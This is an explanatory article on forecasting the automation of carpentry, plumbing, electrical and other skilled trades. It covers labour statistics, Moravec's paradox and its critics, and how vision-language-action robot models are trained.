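# Forecasting the automation of skilled manual trades

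## What tradespeople do, and what "automated" would mean

Skilled manual trades are occupations such as carpentry, plumbing, electrical work and repair, in which people combine hand skill with judgement on sites that vary from job to job. Forecasting their automation means estimating when machines will do that work, how much of it they will do, and what will happen to the people who do it now. Forecasters have tried for decades and have often been wrong, partly because they meant different things by "the work" and "automated".

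### The occupations

Five occupations make up most of the subject. Carpenters build, install and repair frameworks and fixtures, largely in wood. Electricians install and maintain wiring, lighting and control systems. Plumbers, whom US statistics count together with pipefitters and steamfitters, install and maintain pipes. Heating and cooling mechanics look after furnaces, air conditioners and refrigeration equipment. General maintenance and repair workers do jobs that do not need a licensed specialist, such as fixing a dead outlet or a leaking tap.

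The figures below come from five Bureau of Labor Statistics profiles: *Carpenters*; *Electricians*; *General Maintenance and Repair Workers*; *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*; and *Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers*.

| Occupation | US jobs | Median annual pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General maintenance and repair workers | 1,621,800 (2025) | $49,590 |
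| Carpenters | 889,700 (2025) | $60,580 |
| Electricians | 821,000 (2025) | $63,190 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 504,500 (2024) | $63,800 |
| Heating, air conditioning and refrigeration mechanics | 425,200 (2024) | $61,010 |

That is about 4.3 million jobs, or one in forty of the 170.3 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). Four of the five occupations pay well above the $50,980 median for all US workers. The exception is general repair, which pays the least of the five. Its workers may do many unrelated tasks in a day, in several buildings. A machine that replaced them would need the widest range of skills and would save the least in wages per hour.

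Counts of the same trade differ between surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers, found 670,090 carpenters in May 2025, about 220,000 fewer than the table shows. Nearly the whole gap is due to the survey leaving out the self-employed, who make up a quarter of carpenters. Tracking a trade from year to year therefore requires using the same series throughout.

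Most of these workers learn on the job. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, typically with 2,000 hours of paid practice a year, and most states then require a test and a licence.

### New buildings and old ones

Each trade includes both new construction and work in existing buildings. During construction, the walls are open, the drawings are recent, and workers repeat the same tasks in many rooms. Workers in an existing building have to deal with closed walls, occupants, and drawings that may be wrong or lost. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, wiring a new building is often simpler than maintaining equipment in an old one because electricians can reach the wires more easily during construction. Maintenance workers must first find the fault, and the broken part may be hard to reach.

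The other trades divide in a similar way. Some heating technicians only install systems, while others mainly repair them, often in great heat or cold because the system has failed. Plumbers take emergency calls at night. Older buildings typically need more maintenance than new ones, so an ageing building stock adds the kind of work that is hardest to set up to suit a machine. A forecast about electricians based on evidence from new construction covers only part of their work.

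### Hanging one door

A single job can involve more than the name of the trade suggests. For example, the owner of a hundred-year-old house wants a new bedroom door because the old one sticks. The house has settled, and the door frame now leans.

| Step | What the carpenter does | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Finds out why the old door sticks: loose hinges, swollen wood, layers of paint, or a frame that has moved | Thought |
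| Measuring | Takes the width and height at several points and both diagonals, and checks the sides with a level | Thought, some touch |
| Carrying | Brings the door and tools upstairs and round the landing without marking the walls | Strength, access |
| Cutting | Trims the door to the frame's real shape and cuts recesses for the hinges and latch | Touch, thought |
| Fitting by feel | Stands the door in the opening, feels where it binds, takes it down, shaves the edge, tries again | Touch, strength |
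| Fastening | Drives screws into old wood that may be soft or split, often while kneeling in a corner | Touch, access |
| Correcting | Packs out a hinge or moves the latch plate until the door closes cleanly | Thought, touch |
| Dealing with the customer | Agrees the work and the price, explains surprises, cleans up | Thought, conversation |

The two diagonals of a true rectangle are equal. If the top of a door frame 30 inches wide and 80 inches high has slid half an inch sideways, the diagonals differ by about a third of an inch. A square door hung parallel to the leaning sides meets the top of the frame at a slight angle, so the gap there changes by about three-sixteenths of an inch from one corner to the other. That is more than the gap of around an eighth of an inch that carpenters usually leave, so the door jams unless someone cuts its top on a slant. The door may also drift open or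 shut because its hinges lean.

Most of these operations are ordinary. *About Carpentry Technology*, a course page from Stevens College, a technical college in Pennsylvania, lists measuring and marking, cutting, installing fixtures, and checking them with a plumb bob and level among its students' tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the work also involves loads of up to 100 pounds and cramped spaces, and requires the ability to modify materials and make adjustments on site.

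The work is hard for a machine because the steps depend on one another. The carpenter decides each cut by how the door feels during fitting, since a door cut exactly to its nominal size would not fit. The carpenter cannot put back wood that has been planed off, and a wrong diagnosis wastes all the work that follows.

Hanging a door is easier in a new house than in an old one. The door often arrives from the factory already hinged in its frame, and the installer sets the whole unit into an opening with room to adjust it. This removes much of the cutting and fitting by feel, and most of the diagnosis. The claim "a robot can hang a door" could therefore be true of new houses years before it is true of old ones.

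### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

Economists use coarser units than these steps. A task is one piece of work, such as cutting a stud or tracing a leak, and an occupation is the set of tasks that one kind of worker performs. The standard US source for both is O*NET, a government database that describes each occupation by its tasks and the abilities it requires.

O*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 47-2031.00*, which covers carpenters, puts installing a door under a single broad task, "Install structures or fixtures, such as windows, frames, floorings, trim, or hardware". That task covers work in both old and new houses. The list also includes related tasks from other occupations, such as fixing glass doors into frames and bolting on their hinges. A machine that mastered door installation would therefore take over part of several occupations but might not replace any of them.

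The bundles are broad. O*NET OnLine, the database's public site, puts bridge carpenters, cabinet makers and scaffold builders under a single code. Virginia Career VIEW, a state careers site that reprints O*NET data, lists patching plaster, doing minor plumbing and preparing cost estimates for clients among carpenters' tasks. The database also rates each task's importance. O*NET OnLine's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* gives shutting off the water or steam to a section of pipe a score of 80 and labels it "core".

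O*NET also scores abilities. Virginia Career VIEW's *Carpenters* gives 72 for problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong or about to go wrong) and 72 for visualization (imagining how something will look once it or its parts have moved). Manual dexterity and finger dexterity each score 65.5. By this measure, carpentry depends on noticing problems and visualizing at least as much as on dexterity, which fits the door example. But the scores describe demands on a human worker and don't measure how hard an ability is to build into a machine, or how much one door frame differs from the next. This limits the exposure indexes that economists compute from O*NET.

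### Kinds of robot

"Robot", like "job", is a loose term. The classic scripted industrial robot is an arm bolted to a factory floor. An engineer programs its movements, clamps hold every part in a known place, and the arm repeats the same motion thousands of times. It could hang identical doors in identical frames all day, but if a frame had moved half an inch, an arm without sensors to detect the shift would drive the screw into the wrong place.

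Single-task construction robots work outside the factory, but each still does one narrow job, such as drilling ceilings or laying blocks. Workers set up the machine and do the rest of the work. A mobile arm is more general. It is a robot arm on a wheeled or tracked base that can travel to the work, though most wheeled bases cannot climb stairs. A humanoid has roughly the shape of a person, with two arms and usually two legs. The argument for this shape is that houses have stairs, handles and tools made for human bodies, but the shape does not give the robot the skill to do the work.

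A robot's skill depends on how it is controlled, and the newer approach is to use a learned model. Developers train a robot foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to control robots on many tasks. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Any of the bodies above can run a learned model or follow a script. For the old door frame, control matters more than the number of legs, because an engineer can't script the movements for a frame that nobody has measured yet.

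A video of a humanoid robot does not show which kind of control it is using. In a 2023 promotional video, Boston Dynamics's humanoid Atlas crossed a mock worksite, threw a bag of tools up through scaffolding and did a somersault. Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, explained in WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I* that the surroundings in such demonstrations are controlled and known beforehand. A plumber, by contrast, may go from a cramped row house with rusty pipes to a new apartment on the same day. Krishnaswamy was speaking before robot foundation models had spread, so his remarks are a poor guide to what learned control can do now, but his point about demonstrations is still useful when judging a video.

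### Four thresholds

The same WHYY story has a forecast in it. In 1981 a friend urged Roger Wakefield, then 16 and managing a hamburger restaurant in Texas, to take up plumbing, because robots would never be able to do it. Wakefield became a master plumber. The friend did not say what would prove the forecast wrong, and it might have been a robot joining two pipes in a laboratory or a country with no plumbers left. At least four thresholds lie along that range:

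1. Someone has shown a robot doing the task. This establishes that the task is physically possible for a machine. It leaves open how many attempts failed, whether a person was steering by teleoperation, and how far the makers had prepared the room.
2. A robot does the task in paid work. A customer pays for the result, in a place that the robot's maker did not arrange, and somebody bears the cost when it goes wrong.
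3. The robot is cost-competitive, meaning that it does the task for no more than a human worker would cost. The sum has to include transport, setting up, any person who stands by, and the doors it ruins.
4. Employment in the trade falls because of it.

Each threshold applies to a particular task in a particular setting. A robot might pass the third threshold in new hotel corridors before it passes the first in old houses. Pay also matters, because the same machine could cost less than hiring some carpenters and more than hiring others. The lowest-paid tenth of US carpenters earn under $40,410 a year, and the best-paid tenth earn over $99,910.

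Demand for the work separates the third threshold from the fourth. If hours per worker stay the same, employment in a trade is the amount of work customers want multiplied by the labour each unit takes. Suppose robots cut the labour in an average carpentry job by 20 per cent. If customers then order 25 per cent more carpentry, because it has become cheaper or for some unrelated reason, employment does not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Demand often rises for reasons other than price. US construction added 120,000 jobs in the year to August 2026, according to Contractor's *US Construction Sector Sees Steady Job Growth with 120,000 New Positions* (2026), and data centres drove some of the recent hiring.

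The fourth threshold includes the words "because of it" because employment in a trade can fall for reasons other than automation. The number of carpenters in full-time wage and salary jobs fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2025, from 942,000 to 757,000, according to *Employed full time*, a household-survey series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In 2005 it was 1,213,000. Building booms and slumps, along with the noise in any sample survey, explain such swings far better than robots do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that prefabrication, the making of building parts in factories, also reduces the need for carpenters on site. Carpentry employment could therefore shrink even if robots never did carpenters' work on site.

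The forecast "robots will hang doors by 2030" would come true at the first threshold if a company filmed a humanoid fitting a new door into a leaning frame in 2029, even on the ninth attempt. Suppose that no contractor bought the machine, and that carpentry employment grew by 4 per cent between 2025 and 2035, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects. Anyone who had taken the forecast to mean that carpenters would be losing their jobs by 2030 would then have been wrong.

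Citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected 4 per cent against a prediction of rapid automation is circular, because the Bureau assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. It cautions that if progress ran much faster, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The Bureau also observes that technology has tended to change occupations gradually, often by altering the mix of tasks within them. That is a fair reading of the past, but it does not settle whether future change will be faster.

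Even a real fall in employment could happen without dismissals. The Bureau expects about 62,800 openings for carpenters a year, and growth accounts for only about 3,500 of them. The rest, equal to nearly 7 per cent of the present workforce, replace people who retire or move to other work. If contractors stopped filling those places, the trade could shrink by that much in a year, and people seeking apprenticeships would notice first.

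## Moravec's paradox: the argument that manual skill comes last

Moravec's paradox is the observation that engineers have usually found reasoning easier to build into machines than physical skill, though many people would guess the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Applied to jobs, the paradox implies that machines will take over an accountant's work before a plumber's.

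Others made similar remarks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 1994 that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that early AI researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and calculus, and had not counted telling a cup from a chair or walking from the bedroom to the living room.

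### Three separate claims

People who cite the paradox often treat three separate claims as one. The computing claim is that perception and movement need far more computation than reasoning does. The evolutionary claim explains why. The forecast is that machines will master manual work after mental work.

The computing claim came from laboratory experience. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and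 unreliable. Moravec judged the average computer of the time to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

The evolutionary claim is that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made large parts of the brain very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it poorly, which is why it feels hard and why a modest computer can beat them at it.

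The forecast also assumes that a lack of computing power is what holds robots back. Otherwise, a task that takes a million times more computation would not necessarily be automated later. Moravec believed that robots lacked computing power, and tried to measure how much more they needed.

### From a retina to a date

The estimate starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took it in these steps:

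1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 1 billion (10⁹) instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

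The 1988 estimate used the same retina figure but came to 10¹³ for the brain. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the earlier calculation scaled up by the number of nerve cells and the later one by volume, because brain cells tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

To estimate a date, Moravec assumed that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000. In 1998 a typical AI or robotics program had about 500 million instructions per second available, and reaching 100 trillion takes just under 18 doublings. If computers doubled in power every year, as Moravec thought they were then doing, they would reach that level in about 2016. If they doubled every 18 months, they would reach it in 2024, and if every two years, in 2033. Moravec's estimate was the 2020s, with home computers having that much power before 2030.

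Moravec used chess to check the estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison adds little support for the estimate.

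The retina is the weaker part of the estimate. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson et al., 1998), the computer scientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, specialised and highly optimised, and may be a poor guide to the dense three-dimensional wiring of the cortex. Moravec agreed that it was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed.

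| Estimate | Retina, operations per second | Scaling factor | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10⁹ | 10⁴ | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10⁹ | 10⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, with Moravec's retina figure | 10⁹ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith, with neural-network models of the retina | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

Carlsmith put more weight on a different method, which counts signals between nerve cells, and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not to be enough. That is ten times Moravec's later figure. Because computing power grows exponentially, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the predicted date by only three to seven years.

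In processing speed, at least, the hardware has now more or less arrived, and Moravec's 1998 forecast has held up well. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* page lists a $5,499 computer for robots with a top speed of 2,070 trillion operations per second, about 20 times Moravec's estimate. The units differ, though. One of Moravec's instructions could add two ten-digit numbers, according to his *Rise of the Robots*. NVIDIA counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Halving the figure once to exclude the zeros and twice more to allow for 16-bit numbers leaves about 260 trillion, which is still above Moravec's estimate but only a quarter of Carlsmith's. Moravec also called for 100 million megabytes of memory, far more than any robot carries.

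The computer costs about five weeks of a carpenter's median pay, but no robot on sale can do a carpenter's job. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition, came from fields that other researchers had avoided because they thought computing power limited them. Those researchers chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster computers would not necessarily help. Moravec replied that intuitive skill needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed, but that computing power was limiting progress for the time being. For manual work, Hanson's objection now looks stronger than the reply. Carlsmith likewise warned that having the hardware to run a brainlike system is different from having the software, or the data and computing power to train it.

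### A delay and not a barrier

Moravec thought manual work would eventually be automated too. The 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that is slowly flooding as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

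The timetable in *The Universal Robot* was faster in places. Moravec expected general-purpose robots to clean bathrooms, tune cars and do "detailed earthmoving and stonework" between 2000 and 2010. Robots that learned from experience would follow by 2020, and robots that rehearsed tasks in simulation by 2030. Robots would gain humanlike reasoning only in the 2030s, and from about 2050 their successors could replace people in every essential task. Stonemasons would therefore face competition decades before robots could reason like people. This timetable is compatible with Moravec's explanation of why manual skill is hard, because the explanation does not specify how long each kind of skill will take to automate.

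### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

A related argument draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and applied it to jobs. A programmer writing conventional software has to spell out the rules for a task, but a carpenter can feel where a door binds and know how much to shave off without being able to state the rule. Autor argued that computers took over work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and left people the work that requires judgement or adapting to physical surroundings. This helps to explain why employment grew in high-paid and low-paid jobs while it shrank in the middle.

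Polanyi's paradox applies to a different set of workers from Moravec's. An experienced negotiator has plenty of tacit knowledge but needs little dexterity, so only Polanyi's argument suggests the job is hard to automate. Polanyi's argument also depends on how engineers build the machine. As Autor recognised, a learned model needs examples instead of rules, and language models have picked up a good deal of unstated know-how from text. For manual skill, the obstacle then becomes a shortage of examples, since few people have recorded what a carpenter's hands feel.

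In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) bases the argument on evolution. Erdil reasons that the human genome's 3 billion base pairs cannot specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one, so evolution must have shaped the brain's design and its way of learning, while each person learns the skills themselves. By Erdil's estimate, a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computation in training, and far more data. Erdil infers that where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms, which natural selection would have refined most for skills that are both ancient and important to survival.

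Erdil adds that such skills can be recognized by how little people vary in them. The best mathematicians are many times more productive than a typical one, while nearly everyone can walk and pick up a cup. People judge a skill to be hard when experts are far ahead of everyone else, so they overlook the difficulty of skills that everyone has. Erdil expected early automation of abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of management. The work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons would be automated later.

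In a comment on the essay, Stuart Buck said that physical skill also varies enormously, citing Olympic gymnasts. Another reader answered that the essay's point was about ancient activities. This reader noted that a fast runner finishes a marathon in about two hours and an ordinary person can walk it in about nine, but an ordinary chess player given four or five times as long to think would not beat a champion.

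The trades mix old skills with new ones, so neither example settles where they belong. Gripping a screwdriver while balancing on a ladder fits Erdil's description of an ancient skill. Working out why a circuit keeps tripping is a recent skill that takes years to learn, and it is more like debugging software than like walking. Erdil's reasoning suggests that machines will learn to diagnose the fault well before they can reach into the wall and fix it.

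### Turning the argument into scores

Jacob Schaal, then at the London School of Economics, used these ideas to score the whole US labour market. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three AI models rate more than 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four questions, with 2 meaning easiest to automate:

- How much does performance vary between workers with the same training? More variation scores higher.
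- How many digital examples of the task exist? More examples score higher.
- How much tacit knowledge does it take? Less scores higher.
- How large is the human brain's advantage, for instance in handling objects or combining the senses? A smaller advantage scores higher.

Each task's score is the average of its four ratings, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with O*NET's "core" tasks counting double. A repair rated 1 for variation and 0 on the other three would score 0.25 out of 2.

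Maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked as the least exposed groups, and management, STEM and the sciences as the most exposed. Schaal names the occupations at the extremes but doesn't list a score for each trade. The five least exposed include riggers, power-line installers and repairers of heat-resistant linings, all of whom do physical work on varied sites.

This ranking cannot count as independent evidence for the paradox, because the theory is built into the scoring. The instructions to the AI models give "Repair plumbing in residential buildings" as an example of a task that should score 0 on the brain's advantage. Schaal took a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index of how much time language models could save on each task as support for the method, but both indexes use AI models' ratings of the same database, and both give higher scores to work done on a computer. The correlation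 cannot show whether construction will still rank low once robots improve. The index does give researchers a clear set of the theory's predictions to compare with the order in which automation happens.

### Narayanan's case against the paradox

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan points out that nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean rating how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then plotting one set of ratings against the other.

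Narayanan suspects that the apparent pattern comes from which tasks researchers talk about. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and nobody remarks on them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, attract little serious work. Researchers concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer, which is a good research challenge because people do it more easily than AI, and searching the web, which makes a good product because it is easy for computers and hard for people.

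If there were 100 tasks of each of these four kinds, knowing that a task was hard for people would not help predict whether it was hard for AI. But if we left out the 200 tasks that nobody discusses, every remaining task that is hard for people would be easy for AI. The paradox would then appear in the remaining tasks even though it was absent from the full set.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's idea that reasoning is easy came from programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed worlds with fixed rules but failed outside them, because reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which is itself supposed to be hard for machines. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on much older abilities and may not be a separate skill. Narayanan suggests that other factors limit what AI can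 learn, such as whether it gets quick and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, but there is no comparable way to judge legal arguments.

Narayanan's main example against using the paradox for prediction is computer vision. People cited it as an illustration of the paradox until deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind deep learning had existed since the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. Narayanan concludes that relying on the paradox to rule out a breakthrough in robotics gives false comfort, and that relying on it to predict imminent superhuman reasoning is alarmist. Since new technology spreads slowly even after a breakthrough, Narayanan thinks governments should prepare for capabilities that already exist instead of trying to guess the next one.

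The point about selection works well against the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but it is weaker against a forecast about the trades. Plumbing is in the forecast because employers pay people to do it, not because it made an interesting research problem, and the forecaster only has to ask whether machines will learn it before or after other paid work. The vision example also partly supports Moravec. By Narayanan's own account, the breakthrough had to wait until researchers began using graphics processors for AI, which fits Moravec's claim that perception was short of computing power.

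The claim that the paradox has no predictive power now looks too strong. Narayanan described AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research as "still very much unsolved", but in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Erdil had listed mathematical reasoning among the skills that would be automated early. However, Narayanan's point about feedback also explains this success, because a computer can check a proof. It also gives a different reason to expect slow progress in robotics. A plumber can tell at once whether a joint leaks, but a robot practising on real pipes uses time and material on every attempt.

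### Five cases

Chess fits the paradox best. Machines beat the world champion in 1997, when moving the pieces was still the harder engineering problem.

Language fits Moravec's paradox badly. Almost every child learns to talk without lessons, and Moravec ranked social interaction among the hardest abilities to automate, yet fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots. Erdil's version of the theory can account for this, because language is recent in evolutionary terms and the written record supplied enormous amounts of training data. But Erdil wrote two years after ChatGPT came out, so the example of language helped to shape this version and cannot also be used to test it.

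Evolutionary age is a poor guide to the order in which robots learn physical skills. Walking is far older than tool use, so if older skills were always harder to automate, robots should have learned to use tools first. Yet Boston Dynamics's Atlas was turning somersaults in 2023, when no humanoid could yet do ordinary repair work.

Driving is a modern skill that relies on ancient abilities to see and to judge movement. Self-driving cars now operate on public roads, after more than 15 years of testing by Waymo alone. The long delay fits Moravec's view that perception is hard for machines. But a car only has to steer, speed up and brake, and its task is to avoid contact with objects, so its success gives little evidence about automating work that consists of handling them.

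The computing estimate started from the eye, so it could not account for touch. Grasping, the skill closest to the trades, shows this most clearly. In 1998 Moravec thought that 10 billion instructions per second would let a robot find three-dimensional objects in clutter. Robots now have thousands of times that much computing power, and many can find the objects. But picking up an object and using it also requires a hand that can feel contact, and Brooks regards the lack of one as a central weakness of today's robots.

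### Order and dates

The argument gives forecasters some reason to expect machines to do the thinking in a trade before the handwork. Fault-finding, measuring from images and preparing estimates should be automated before fitting by feel. The computing claim, the evolutionary claim and the shortage of recorded examples all support this order, although they overlap too much to count as three independent pieces of evidence. The argument is much less useful for predicting the order in which different manual tasks will be automated, as walking shows, and it offers no basis for predicting whether carpenters will keep their jobs longer than electricians.

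Moravec's paradox gives no usable date for automating the trades. Moravec's calculation predicted fairly well when a certain amount of computing power would become cheap, but it left out training data, sensors and reliability. The paradox also doesn't imply a long wait, because enough computing power would already be available if engineers removed those obstacles.

Erdil advises using comparisons with the brain alongside other methods, such as extrapolating recent trends. The comparisons are most useful for tasks that AI cannot do at all, where there may be no other evidence. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that once machines reach minimal competence at a task, extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast they will improve. Robots can now do many simple manual tasks at least some of the time, so for those tasks their measured record should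 count for more than how long the human hand has had to evolve.

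## How robots learn manual skills, and what their hands lack

Robots that handle many kinds of objects mostly learn from examples. People steer a robot through a task many times, and engineers train a model to produce similar movements when the robot's cameras show a similar scene. Most of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which can already fold laundry and make espresso. Whether they can learn plumbing depends largely on how much training data engineers can collect and whether that data has to include what a plumber feels by touch.

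### From camera images to movement

The company Physical Intelligence has published a series of VLAs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one with about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It controls several kinds of robot arm, all with simple two-fingered grippers. Suppose that someone asks the robot to peel vegetables:

1. Up to four cameras supply images from the present and the last few seconds. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
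2. A text prompt gives the task, "peel vegetables", and the next step, "pick up the peeler". Either a person or a second model chooses the next step.
3. A vision-language model, which Google had already trained on pictures and text, processes the images and the prompt.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, turns the result into 50 small movements. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so this is one second of motion.
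5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and the model then makes a new prediction from new images.

Most of these robots therefore follow each prediction for no more than half a second. If the peeler slides across the table, the next prediction starts from its new position.

The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in five rounds of correction. The randomness is useful because demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach around the left side of a bowl and half around the right, the average of their movements runs into the bowl. Different random starting points lead the model to one route or the other.

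The prompt can also include a picture, drawn by an image-generating model, of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. The picture can show how to grip the handle, which an instruction like "open the fridge door" does not specify. The inputs include no touch or force readings, so the model has to infer contact from images and joint positions.

### Six sources of training data

The basic training method is imitation. Let *o* stand for the recent images and joint positions, *C* for the prompt, and *a* for the movements that came next in a recording. Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the average of log π_θ(*a* | *o*, *C*), where π_θ(*a* | *o*, *C*) is the probability the model assigns to those movements. In practice the action expert optimises an approximation to this objective.

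Robots get their most direct examples from teleoperation. An operator often moves one pair of robot arms by hand while a second pair copies them, and repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, according to a description by the roboticist Benjie Holson that Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Every hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time.

Pooling data from different robots makes those hours more useful, because a skill recorded on one robot can transfer to another. Physical Intelligence recorded laundry folding mainly on small, light arms, and never on a pair of longer, heavier industrial arms. When Ai and colleagues ran the model on the industrial arms, it folded shirts successfully in 80 per cent of attempts. The people who recorded the examples usually tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits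 the industrial arms.

Ai and colleagues trained the model on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones. People rated the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and these labels were included in the prompt. At run time, they prompt the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as worse recordings were added with labels, but adding them without labels could make the model worse. They also found that removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth did.

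Robots can also learn from their own attempts. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task, receives a score, and training makes the more successful actions more likely. Physical Intelligence used this method for π*0.6 in November 2025 to make robots faster and more successful at particular tasks. The company then added recordings of those attempts to the training data for π0.7, a general model that matched the specialised π*0.6 models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry.

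Practice in simulation costs much less than practice on a real robot, and it works well for walking. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance and movement controller for a humanoid, which the company trained entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 environments at once. Handling objects is harder to simulate. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) explains that friction and tiny deformations are difficult to measure, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The newsletter topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports a comparison of three physics simulators with measurements of real objects. None was accurate throughout, and the largest errors involved fast-moving cloth, soft solids and sudden impacts, which are also part of hammering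 a nail.

The sixth source is video of people at work, which has produced the largest gains of 2026.

Whatever the mixture, developers usually finish by fine-tuning, or training the general model a little further on examples of one job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company's partners record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this cycle, the robot maker Almond had a robot removing rough edges from parts for its own assembly.

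### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of how much robot data is missing comes from Goldberg. It compares two amounts of time:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large vision-language model. For a sense of scale, reading 11 trillion words at 240 a minute, without a break, takes about 87,000 years.
2. The largest collection of robot data that Goldberg knew of, with video matched to motor commands, came to about one year. Many robots and operators had recorded it in under a year.
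3. At that rate, a robot collection as large as the language collection would take 100,000 years.

The third step assumes that the rate never rises. If the amount recorded each year doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in 17 years, or in six if the amount grew tenfold annually. The figure measures the gap in 2025 and is a poor basis for predicting when it will close.

The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, but people need far less. An electrician's apprenticeship includes 8,000 to 10,000 hours of paid practice, or about one year of round-the-clock recording. Adding every waking hour of the apprentice's first 18 years brings the total to about 13 years. No current training method works with so little, so the gap still matters, but better methods could close much of it without more data.

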